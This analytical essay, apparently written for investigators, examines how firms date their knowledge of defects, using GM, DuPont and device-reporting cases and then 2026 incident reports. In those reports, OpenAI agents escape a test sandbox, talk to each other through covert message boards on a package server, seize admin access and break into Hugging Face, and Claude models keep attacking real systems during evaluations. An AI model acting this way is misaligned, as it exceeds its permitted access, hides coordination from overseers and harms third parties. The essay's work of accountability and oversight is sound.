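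On April 29, 2013, the Meltons' lawyer showed the x-rays to the switch engineer, who denied under oath that he knew of any change. The next day, the engineer took two switches apart and saw the difference. According to Fortune (2014), he maintains that he does not remember authorising the change. GM announced its first recall on February 7, 2014.

When a change isn't labelled, its date is lost because the old and new versions look the same, and an effect seems to start or stop for no reason. Investigators can recover the date from kept specimens, even if the people involved deny that anything changed, or from written records. A note in GM's files from March 2007 mentioned the stronger plunger, so a thorough search of the company's records could have solved the puzzle six years earlier.

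The engineer's motive is disputed, but changing a part without giving it a new number doesn't prove a cover-up. According to WardsAuto's *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*, the head of Delphi, which supplied the switch, told Congress that only 40% of the 120,000 changes carmakers requested in the previous year came with a new part number. An AI developer creates the same difficulty when it alters a hosted model's weights, harness or standing instructions but keeps the model's name, and it may do so simply out of habit.

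### When GM knew

GM's date of knowledge depends on the definition of the defect. Someone who asks about the loose key gets an answer ten years earlier than someone who asks about the airbags:

| | The key turns too easily | The loose key can disable the airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in cars on sale | 2002 | 2002 |
| First record | 2001, in tests of early switches | July 2005, in data from a fatal crash |
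| Constructive knowledge | Early 2002 at the latest | Arguably 2007 |
| Knowledge | Early 2002 | Spring 2012 |
| Public disclosure | June 2005 | February 2014 |

The 2005 entry for the airbags depends on the Cobalt's data module, which could record after the power failed. Two people had already died in 2004 in crashes of another GM model, the Saturn Ion, whose airbags did not inflate. The Ion's module could not record anything after the power failed, so those crashes left no record of the key's position. The 2007 entry is arguable because a police officer and researchers at Indiana University linked the key to the airbags that year, and GM had access to their reports.

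GM asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long. He told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). He found that GM's engineers in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that a key in the Accessory position would disable the airbags. GM's chief executive said the inquiry had revealed no conspiracy to hide the facts (DBusiness, *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*).

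The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accused him of building "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and leaving out material showing that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. His independence is questionable because prosecutors addressed the 2015 agreement to him and two colleagues as GM's lawyers. But many of his findings damaged the company that had hired him, and prosecutors credited GM with supplying "unvarnished facts". His damaging findings therefore deserve more trust than his finding that there was no conspiracy. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* cites his report as saying that some GM employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The lack of written evidence from those meetings is therefore only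 weak evidence that nobody there knew about the defect.

GM's ignorance about the airbags before 2012 looks largely genuine, but the company's own actions prolonged it. In 2005, a manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the regulator's attention, so a dealer who searched for that word would not have found it.

GM's conduct from spring 2012 onwards fits the predicted pressure better. U.S. law gave carmakers five working days to report a defect after determining that it affected safety. At GM, only a committee of three vice-presidents could make that determination. GM staff kept the switch out of the formal process for well over a year, then postponed the committee's decision from November 18, 2013 to December 3, then December 17, and finally January 31. They had practical reasons, such as wanting enough parts for repairs, but some also worried about how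 the timeline would look to the regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice counted from spring 2012, when staff understood the danger, and put the delay at about 20 months. An AI developer could likewise delay its official date of knowledge by postponing a meeting, so an investigator should ask when the people who prepared the meeting first understood the problem.

### What the PFAS makers knew

PFAS are synthetic chemicals, used in non-stick pans and fabric treatments, that persist in the environment and the human body. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared what the manufacturers DuPont and 3M knew about the dangers of PFAS with what scientists had published. To learn what the companies knew, they read 39 documents, dated 1961 to 2006, that the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont. They then searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for research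 published from 1940 to 2002. The search returned 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980.

"The Devil They Knew", a study of industry documents on PFAS, found that the industry had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before public findings reported it. The paper also gives a gap of forty years, counting from a 1970 document that called one PFAS compound "highly toxic when inhaled". The size of the gap depends on which findings are compared. DuPont's chief toxicologist reported enlarged livers in rats in 1961, and published animal studies began showing liver damage in the 1980s, about two decades later. Firm public evidence of disease in people came only in 2011, from a science panel created by a legal settlement, so measuring from the 1961 rat findings to that evidence gives a gap of fifty years.

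The threshold a company chooses can delay the date when it recognizes a hazard. In 1978, for example, DuPont's company doctor found raised liver enzymes in an "unusually large percentage" of employees working near Teflon, nearly four times the rate in a control group. DuPont had two laboratories re-examine the samples, and they defined the normal range differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive range and then found no conclusive evidence of a health problem. An AI developer could do the same by looking at a model's scores and then raising the success rate that counts as a capability.

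Other documents are more direct evidence of concealment. DuPont did not tell its employees that two of eight babies in a survey of exposed workers had birth defects. Eight pregnancies are too few to prove a cause, but the company was concerned enough to move women away from the chemical. In 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency brought a case against DuPont for failing to report what it "knew or should have known". DuPont settled for about $16.5 million, less than 2% of a year's revenue from the chemical. A penalty that small is unlikely to have made early disclosure cheaper than silence.

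The 39 documents are limited because they came from one lawyer's lawsuits against DuPont. They can prove that someone at the company knew something by a certain date, but they are poor evidence of how the whole company weighed what it knew, and they cannot show how often firms conceal dangers. The industry also published some of what it knew. In 1980, 3M's medical director published the finding that its workers had elevated levels of these chemicals in their blood.

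### How often firms report late

Records from a whole industry better show how common delay is. Makers of medical devices in the US must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning of them. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines the 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022. For each, it counts the days from the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event to the date the FDA received the report.

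Manufacturers sent 71% of the adverse event reports on time. Another 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1% arrived later than that. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but that figure must include the reports without usable dates. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with valid dates. Three manufacturers and 13 devices account for more than half of these late reports.

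These figures only partly support the idea of deliberate delay. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, against 6.9% for low-risk ones, as one would expect if firms delay bad news. But manufacturers were late with only about 7% of all death reports, compared with 14% of all malfunction reports, although a death is worse news. The researchers could not establish why firms reported late, and a backlog at three companies would produce much the same totals as a policy of stalling. The true delays may be longer than the study found, because each manufacturer supplies the date from which its delay is measured.

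For car recalls, even that date is missing, so *Hiding in the Herd*, by Mukherjee, Ball, Wowak and colleagues, looks for delay in the timing of the recalls. Of 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013, 73% came in clusters, which lasted 34 days on average, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Automakers Hold Recalls To Reduce Negative Attention*. The carmaker that started a cluster suffered a 67% larger stock-price penalty than those that followed, so a firm with a recall to announce gains by waiting for a rival to go first.

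Recalls can also cluster because carmakers share suppliers or because one recall prompts others to check their own cars, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that firms delayed recalls. Wowak told the Mendoza School of Business that the American car regulator does not require firms to report when they learned of a defect, and suggested that it should. Such a rule would let researchers measure the delay instead of inferring it. AI developers' published incident reports would also be easier to compare if each gave the date the developer learned of the problem.

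### The opposite error: early signs look clearer afterwards

Investigators have their own bias, which leads them to date a firm's knowledge earlier. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay staff to watch over a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood. One group decided before the winter. Two other groups acted as jurors after a flood had caused an accident and judged whether the city should have hired the staff. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of the people deciding in advance wanted to hire the staff, while 56.9% of the jurors said the city should have. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

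Other experiments have also found hindsight bias. The Jury Expert describes a 1999 study by Hastie and colleagues in which 33% of participants said beforehand that they would stop a railroad from operating, and 67% called it negligent for operating once they knew of a toxic spill. Legal training may not reduce the bias much. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which professional judges also showed it.

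In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that people who were told how an event had turned out thought that outcome more likely and changed their minds about which earlier facts had been relevant. They were mostly unaware of this, and they overestimated what they and others would have known without being told. An investigator who knows that an AI agent escaped will pick out the alert that pointed to it and pass over others that looked just as worrying at the time.

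The engineer in the invented case closed an alert on April 2 without opening the transcript. If 400 similar alerts came in that month and two of them were real escapes, any given alert had a 0.5% chance of being real, and calling this one a network fault was a reasonable guess. A fair investigator would ask for all 400 alerts and give them to reviewers who don't know which ones were real.

This doesn't necessarily excuse the engineer. If reading a transcript takes ten minutes and costs $20, and one real escape in a hundred leads to the $50 million loss, the expected loss behind each alert is 0.005 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $2,500. The transcript was therefore worth reading, even if the alert was a weaker sign than it seems in hindsight.

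Knowing the outcome can sometimes legitimately help an investigator estimate the earlier risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts should systematically consider what an outcome reveals about that risk. Suppose an investigator thinks a sandbox had either a 1% or a 10% yearly chance of an escape, with both equally likely, for an average of 5.5%. If an escape then happens within the year, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to 9.2%. The investigator is right to raise the estimate of how dangerous the sandbox was, but shouldn't assume that the developer could have done the same before the escape.

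Concerns that people raised before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias, because hindsight cannot explain them. At GM, the manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued during the first engineering inquiry that the switch was a safety problem and that cost should not matter. In June 2005, a Cleveland newspaper writer mocked GM's denial. These warnings do not establish when GM should have known about the airbags, since the manager was worried about the steering and brakes.

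### What carries over to AI

These cases cannot show how often AI developers misdate what they knew. GM's statement of facts, the DuPont documents and the trial data that researchers later used to date the heart risks of the painkiller rofecoxib all became public because somebody sued or prosecuted. Lawyers pursue companies they suspect of hiding something, so the internal memos of a firm that finds a fault and promptly fixes it rarely become public. The device study avoids this problem because it covers every manufacturer that reported, and most of the reports in it were on time.

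The methods outsiders used to correct GM's account apply less well to AI than the motives do. Hood could buy a new switch from a dealer and find old ones in a salvage yard, because GM had sold millions of them. Nobody can buy an old checkpoint of a model that its developer never released. If the developer has published a model's weights, outsiders are at least as well placed as Hood was, because a switch wears with use, while an intact copy of the weights is identical to the original.

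An AI capability is also much harder to define than a faulty part. GM had specified a torque of 15 newton-centimetres for the switch before it sold any of the cars, so the engineers in the salvage yard could identify a defective switch with a scale made for weighing fish. A better scale would not have made the old switch any looser, but a better harness can change the date of an AI capability. Even GM's precise specification could establish only when the key turned too easily, not when the company understood what a loose key would do to the airbags.

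## How the dates moved in the 2026 incident reports

OpenAI gave four public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in within 36 days, and Anthropic gave three accounts of its own incidents in about six weeks. In both cases, the earliest date moved back by months. Unlike General Motors' internal dates, these dates appear in documents the companies published, so anyone can compare them.

An investigator can compare the accounts most easily by placing them side by side in order of publication. For each change, the investigator should note whether the developer added an event, searched more material, changed a definition or explained the same event differently. A new definition or explanation can change what the date refers to without changing the date.

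### OpenAI's accounts from July 21 to August 26

In its notice of July 21, OpenAI described a single episode, in which models being tested exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called these findings preliminary and mentioned no earlier escapes.

OpenAI also wrote in the July notice that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which is true in a narrow sense, but a reader could easily have credited the team with catching the break-in itself. The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On July 19, an alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's servers. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel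 some credentials that its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's staff had found the activity on their own servers, but they needed Hugging Face's answer to connect it with the break-in.

OpenAI updated the notice on July 28 and 29. It had first called the more capable of the two models involved a "pre-release model", but now described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services, in some cases during other evaluations. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted these updates with the 23-page report Hugging Face had just published.

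One sentence in the July 28 update shows why an investigator should copy qualifiers word for word. OpenAI wrote that no models planned for upcoming release "were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". In August, it added that agents running another internal model had regained administrator access to an OpenAI server on July 19. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but its later training was different and OpenAI did not plan to release it. The statements are compatible because the July one covers only the attack on Hugging Face.

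The largest change came on August 5, when two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, traced the events back to early May in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Willison's timeline of the talk, OpenAI started a training run on May 7, and the next day an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave files on the package server. Other agents began to exchange messages there. The agents first reached the internet on May 26, took control of the server on June 26, and overloaded it on July 4. None of this had appeared in the July notice or its updates. According to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), OpenAI was still using AI to search more than 7 billion logs, so even these dates were provisional.

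Reporters who heard the same talk disagreed about when the agents took over the server. SC Media placed the takeover between July 4 and 6, while The Register gave June 26. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026), an article on an IT company's website, suggested that the conflict might come from the slides or the reporters' notes. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, however, the agents gained administrator access on June 26, and OpenAI's staff discovered this on July 5. The Register had used the earliest recorded date of access, while SC Media had used the days on which OpenAI found out and responded.

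The August 26 report moved the earliest date again, to April 20. A reader could miss this because OpenAI's main text starts on May 8, and the April file appears only in the table of key events at the end. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, published the same day, still dated the lead-up to May.

### What each of OpenAI's "first" events supports

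The following table matches the main events in OpenAI's technical report with the dates defined earlier. The last column shows when the public could first learn of each event.

| 2026 | Event | Date it supports | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write a first file to the package server | First record of agents using the server in this way | August 26 |
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | First record of agents trying to communicate through the server | August 5 |
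| May 26 | Agents reach outside machines through the package server | First record of getting out, and possibly knowledge, because an internal team noticed at about that time | August 5 for the event, August 26 for the team |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the server | First record of taking over an internal system | August 5 |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the agents' message board | Knowledge of the board among the responders, and arguably constructive knowledge of the takeover | August 26 |
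| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident and finds the takeover | Knowledge of the takeover | August 5 |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | First record of breaking into another company's production systems | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| July 19 | An alert points to unusual activity on OpenAI's servers | Knowledge of the new activity, with the link to Hugging Face following on July 20 | August 5 |

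None of these events establishes when the capability was present. Someone would have to test the checkpoints from the spring to find out. OpenAI has published graphs of how often some unwanted behaviour occurred during a training run, but these don't measure the most the model could have done.

The word "first" in the table is also narrower than it may appear. The April entry covers only one server, and the table lists a separate "first" message on a second server on June 17. Outside access also has two "first" dates. According to the May 26 entry, agents had a way to reach arbitrary outside machines, but the June 4 entry records the first request to an arbitrary destination. OpenAI may be distinguishing two techniques, but someone quoting a single line of the table would not know that.

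Some relevant events are missing from the table. In the main text, OpenAI reports that on May 13, an agent with permitted web access used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. If the capability is using other people's credentials on outside services, the first record predates the July 11 intrusion by at least 59 days. Using an exposed credential takes little skill, much less than breaking into Hugging Face's servers, but it is similar to one of the steps in the later attack.

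The date when agents first broke into another company depends on how a break-in is defined. On July 9, two days before the first confirmed intrusion at Hugging Face, agents ran their own commands in an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online. Modal has said that its own platform was not compromised. The first outside victim was therefore Modal's customer, so a timeline that counts any third party starts earlier than one that starts with Hugging Face.

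### What OpenAI's staff knew before July 11

OpenAI's table of key events also omits the two events that matter most for establishing when the company knew, though both are in the main text. They are the observation by an internal team in late May and the alert of June 27, when a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

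Eight days later, responders to the July 5 incident found that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI says some leaders did not understand the agents' messages at that point, and those leaders may never have heard what the on-call staff saw in June. But some OpenAI staff knew of the message board two weeks before the intrusion. An investigator would want the June 27 ticket, the names of everyone who received it and the reason the on-call staff gave for letting the evaluation continue.

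OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, but it doesn't specify which ones. The company had about 46 days before the intrusion if it means the observation in late May, 14 if it means the June alert, and six if it means the July incident. The appeal to hindsight is convincing for the April file, which nobody could have recognised as the start of anything. It is weaker for June 27, because the responders identified the message board at the time and made a decision about it.

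OpenAI's conduct in early July is some evidence against indifference. It took the server offline, repaired the known flaw and paused the evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. A sincere belief that the problem was fixed would help OpenAI against an accusation of conscious disregard, but it wouldn't change the date OpenAI learned that its agents could take over a server.

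OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The system reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Before the incident, OpenAI had used this kind of monitoring mainly on internal coding work, not on research. The claim supports an earlier date of constructive knowledge only if a careful developer would already have extended the monitoring to cybersecurity tests in July. OpenAI had the basic technique by then, which helps a claimant, but covering millions of research runs may have required much more work.

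At least one date of OpenAI's knowledge can be checked against outside records. The company says that on July 6 it reported the flaw behind the June takeover to JFrog, which makes the server software, so JFrog should have that message. The official records of the flaws JFrog fixed on July 27 are public, and according to noze they credit OpenAI researchers with eight of the nine.

### Anthropic's earliest incident moves from April to January

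Anthropic began its look-back search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents by the following day, notified the affected organisations it could reach on July 27, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. In each incident, a Claude model was taking a test in which it had to break into a fictional company. The prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model attacked real systems. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, and the earliest dated to April.

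In early September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. The July search had missed it because Anthropic used AI agents to identify runs that might have had internet access, and the agents overlooked a batch. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The headline figure of 141,006 included only the runs Anthropic had searched, so readers could not tell from it that some were missing. When a developer reports a look-back search, an investigator should check how it chose the material before considering the results.

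Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

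This is much better evidence than the July search, but an earlier date is still possible. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of a search. A method that caught 70% of such incidents would find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and one that caught half would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, which makes finding them less impressive. The result doesn't cover milder incidents or dangerous actions that left no trace of internet access. It would also help to know how far back the transcripts go, because Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025.

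Anthropic identified the first three incidents on July 24 and learned of the January incident some time in August or early September. The exact day of the later discovery matters because Anthropic published another account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), on August 31 and mentioned only the three incidents identified in July. Anthropic may not yet have found the fourth, or it may have wanted to notify the victims first. The date someone first read the January transcript would settle this.

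The date of constructive knowledge could be months earlier. In July, Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner and that both it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Before the summer, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs now known to be involved, and a 10% sample about a 52% chance. The full search in July produced results within a day, so a search like it was well within Anthropic's means. But that search missed the January incident, so a similar one in February might have missed it too.

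*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the company that built the tests, gives no dates for the incidents and attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario. It treats all later disclosures as the same issue that one of Irregular's customers had reported on July 30. That explanation fits the case in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular timed its post to follow its customers' disclosures, so its account is not a fully independent check on theirs.

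Irregular points out that the real website lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily break into it. The first recorded case of a Claude model breaking into a real system during these tests dates from January, but that is a poor estimate of when Claude models first became able to break into a weakly protected one. They may have had that ability for some time before a configuration error gave one of them the opportunity.

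Public registers of AI incidents can keep showing a date after the developer has corrected it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, dates the incidents between April and July. The AI Incident Database lists the incident date as July 30, the day Anthropic published its first report. Neither entry's dates include the January case, which SecurityWeek reported, so anyone counting incidents by month from either entry would get the wrong result.

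### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It mainly blamed the test setup and thought the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. On August 31, it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour. The September assessment focused on that behaviour, describing models that interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and recklessly pursued the task when this could cause harm.

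The later explanation has better evidence. In July, Anthropic relied largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. It then showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

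The new explanation leaves the January and April dates unchanged but makes them more important. Under the July explanation, the transcripts mainly show when somebody left a connection open, but under the September one they are also early records of a tendency to keep attacking despite signs that the target is real. Anthropic also says it had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. It therefore knew of the general tendency before it knew of any of the break-ins. A claimant could use this to argue that the harm was foreseeable, and Anthropic could answer that nothing in its earlier tests had been this severe.

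The September assessment also weakened a favourable finding from July. The most recent of the first three models had stopped its attack after realising the target was real, and Anthropic had said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

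### What the outside reviewers could check

METR and Redwood Research were not trying to date OpenAI's capabilities, and the terms of their review would have made that difficult. OpenAI said it had started the review period on June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day. Checking whether this was the first time was outside the review's scope. The reviewers also saw only one transcript from before July 6, the one in which the agent gained that access. For the rest of the period before the server was rebuilt, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.

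The June 27 alert and the July 5 incident fell within that period, but the seven agreed questions concerned the agents and the evaluation. OpenAI's own investigation and safeguards were out of scope, so the review contains almost nothing about when OpenAI's staff knew of the problem.

In six days on site, the reviewers questioned nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers, so they could not test whether it could have done the same things earlier or under different instructions. To analyse the transcripts, they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading.

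Even within the agreed period, the transcripts had only approximate start and end times and no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. METR developed its own method for estimating them and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

The estimates agree closely with OpenAI's report, which METR had not seen before publication:

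| Event | METR (UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find working Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40, July 10 | 09:41, July 10 |
| Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face | About 04:40, July 11 | 04:38, July 11 |
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | About 16:00, July 11 | 16:07, July 11 |

This is good evidence that OpenAI did not change the times of the events in the attack itself. The evidence isn't fully independent, because both sets of times ultimately depend on OpenAI's records and METR took some technical details from the companies' own timelines. Hugging Face's logs are a better check for these three events. Nobody outside OpenAI has made a comparable check of the April and May dates, although several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had used improvised message boards since at least May.

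OpenAI used its right to redact the published review to limit direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30 and to withhold some details about how it had trained and used the main model. METR disclosed that some of its own decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by concern that a harsh review might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

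Anthropic's announced terms for METR are broader than METR's terms at OpenAI. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. In July, Anthropic had also said it was discussing access to all transcripts and permission to run the relevant models. Access beyond the incident period matters most for dating, because a reviewer confined to the known incidents cannot find an earlier one. But Anthropic announced these terms in advance, while METR described its terms at OpenAI, and the problems it encountered, after doing the work.

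The agreement with METR helped correct a date before METR published anything, because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of transcripts for METR and found the ones it had missed. However, both reviews began only after an incident, and an evaluator with ongoing access might have prompted the same check sooner.

### Self-interest or haste?

In their first accounts, the companies may have chosen convenient starting points and explanations, then revised them only when they had to. Or they may have published quickly, with incomplete information, and corrected themselves as they learned more.

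The shift to earlier dates is weak evidence of dishonesty, because an honest developer that keeps searching also tends to find earlier events. A better test is whether the developer already knew about the earlier event when it published the later date.

By that test, the July 21 notice is OpenAI's weakest document. OpenAI had opened a security incident on July 5, found that agents had taken over an internal server, and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. It left all of this out of the notice and first described it in public on August 5. The scope OpenAI agreed with METR on July 29 includes the June 26 date, so OpenAI knew that date by then, but its update the same day announced the review without mentioning June. Like the omissions from the notice, this made the break-in look more sudden than it was.

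There are innocent explanations. OpenAI published the notice one day after it connected its models with Hugging Face, and it may not yet have understood how the two incidents were related. A notice about an attack on another company does not have to cover every earlier problem on the developer's own servers. OpenAI also disclosed the July 5 incident only 15 days after the notice, at a public conference.

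The corrections also went against OpenAI's interests. After the Black Hat talk, Forlini (2026) reported that a video of it had gone viral and that many viewers found the details more unsettling than they had expected. OpenAI then published the April file, the late-May observation and the June 27 alert, all of which critics can use against it. State investigators were already interested by then, so OpenAI may have expected some of this to come out anyway. The later disclosures are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of candour than they would have been in July.

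The explanation in Anthropic's July report was convenient for the company, which used it to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's. But there is no sign that Anthropic knew about the January incident at the time. It published the report a week after starting its search and said it would update the report if details changed. Its September assessment also contains admissions that a company concerned only with its liability would probably have avoided. For example, Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one trained without certain exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, although its tests had shown that this version behaved slightly worse. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

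Haste explains Anthropic's changes well. It explains most of OpenAI's, but not why OpenAI waited until August to mention an incident it had investigated in early July. The published record shows that both companies' first accounts were unreliable about when the problems began, and that OpenAI left out a relevant event it already knew about. It does not show that either company deliberately gave a late date.

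OpenAI has not published the records an investigator would need to decide whether that omission was deliberate. The most useful would be drafts of the July 21 notice with reviewers' comments. If an early draft described the July 5 incident and somebody removed the description, the comments might explain why. If no draft mentioned the incident, the investigator would next need to find out whether the notice's writers had been told about it. The state attorneys general's demand that OpenAI preserve everything about the breach should cover both the drafts and the messages about them.

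## Getting the records: preservation, discovery and privilege

OpenAI holds the drafts of its July 21 notice, the ticket for the June 27 alert and the checkpoints from the spring. If OpenAI won't share them, an investigator has to use legal process to get them. The usual order is a letter asking the developer to preserve evidence, then a subpoena, then a lawsuit with document requests, depositions (questioning under oath before trial) and access for experts.

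### The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena

A preservation letter asks a company not to destroy evidence, but it isn't a court order and doesn't require the company to hand anything over. The Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues sent OpenAI such a letter on August 3, 2026. It lists 11 kinds of material and warns of sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. It also demands that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing. This matters for dating a capability because the staff who saw the early signs may be the only people who can explain what they understood at the time.

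Subpoenas are compulsory, and Alabama's consumer-protection law lets the state use one to demand documents before it decides whether to sue. The Alabama Attorney General's Office used that law to issue *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, which is dated August 20 and contains 16 requests with a deadline of September 14. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has a similar tool, the civil investigative demand, which can also require written answers and testimony.

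If a company refuses an agency's demand for records, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. Federal courts apply a lenient test at this stage. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency can therefore often get records before an injured company could.

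Several of the states' requests bear directly on dates:

| Material | Letter item | Subpoena request | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery or awareness of the July intrusion | 2 | 4 | Date of knowledge of the break-in |
| Other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models | 7 | 12 | An earlier first record, and knowledge if staff discussed it |
| Notes that agents left for later agents | 8 | 13 | First record of the notes, and knowledge from OpenAI's response to them |
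| Current and past evaluations of advanced hacking | 6 | 16 | A latest possible date of presence for whatever the models managed to do |
| The unreleased model | 3 | 7 | When OpenAI trained and tested it |
| Staff concerns about the safety of testing | 10 | 8 and 9 | Knowledge or constructive knowledge, in words written before the outcome |
| Superseded drafts | Part of 4 | Instruction 5 | What the writers of a public statement knew when they published it |

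The staff concerns may be the most valuable records, since they are free of hindsight. The drafts come next, because the subpoena treats every version with any difference as a separate document. The recipient would therefore have to produce a draft containing a sentence about the July 5 incident, even if that sentence was later deleted.

The subpoena also requires each file's creation, modification and last-access dates. A transcript's creation date helps to establish the first record. The last-access date may show whether anybody opened the file afterwards, but copying or an automated scan can reset it, so the server's access logs are better evidence.

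### What the requests leave out

The awareness request depends on a definition that starts too late. Alabama defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" mainly by OpenAI's notice, as it stood on August 6, and Hugging Face's technical report. OpenAI had described events from May and June in its Black Hat talk on August 5, but the definition doesn't mention the talk. The definition also includes events "relating to" those in the two documents, so Alabama can argue that it covers the late-May observation and the June 27 alert, and OpenAI can answer that these were separate matters. The requests about other incidents and agents' notes probably cover both events anyway, but a request for everything showing when staff first learned that any model had left its test environment would have avoided the dispute.

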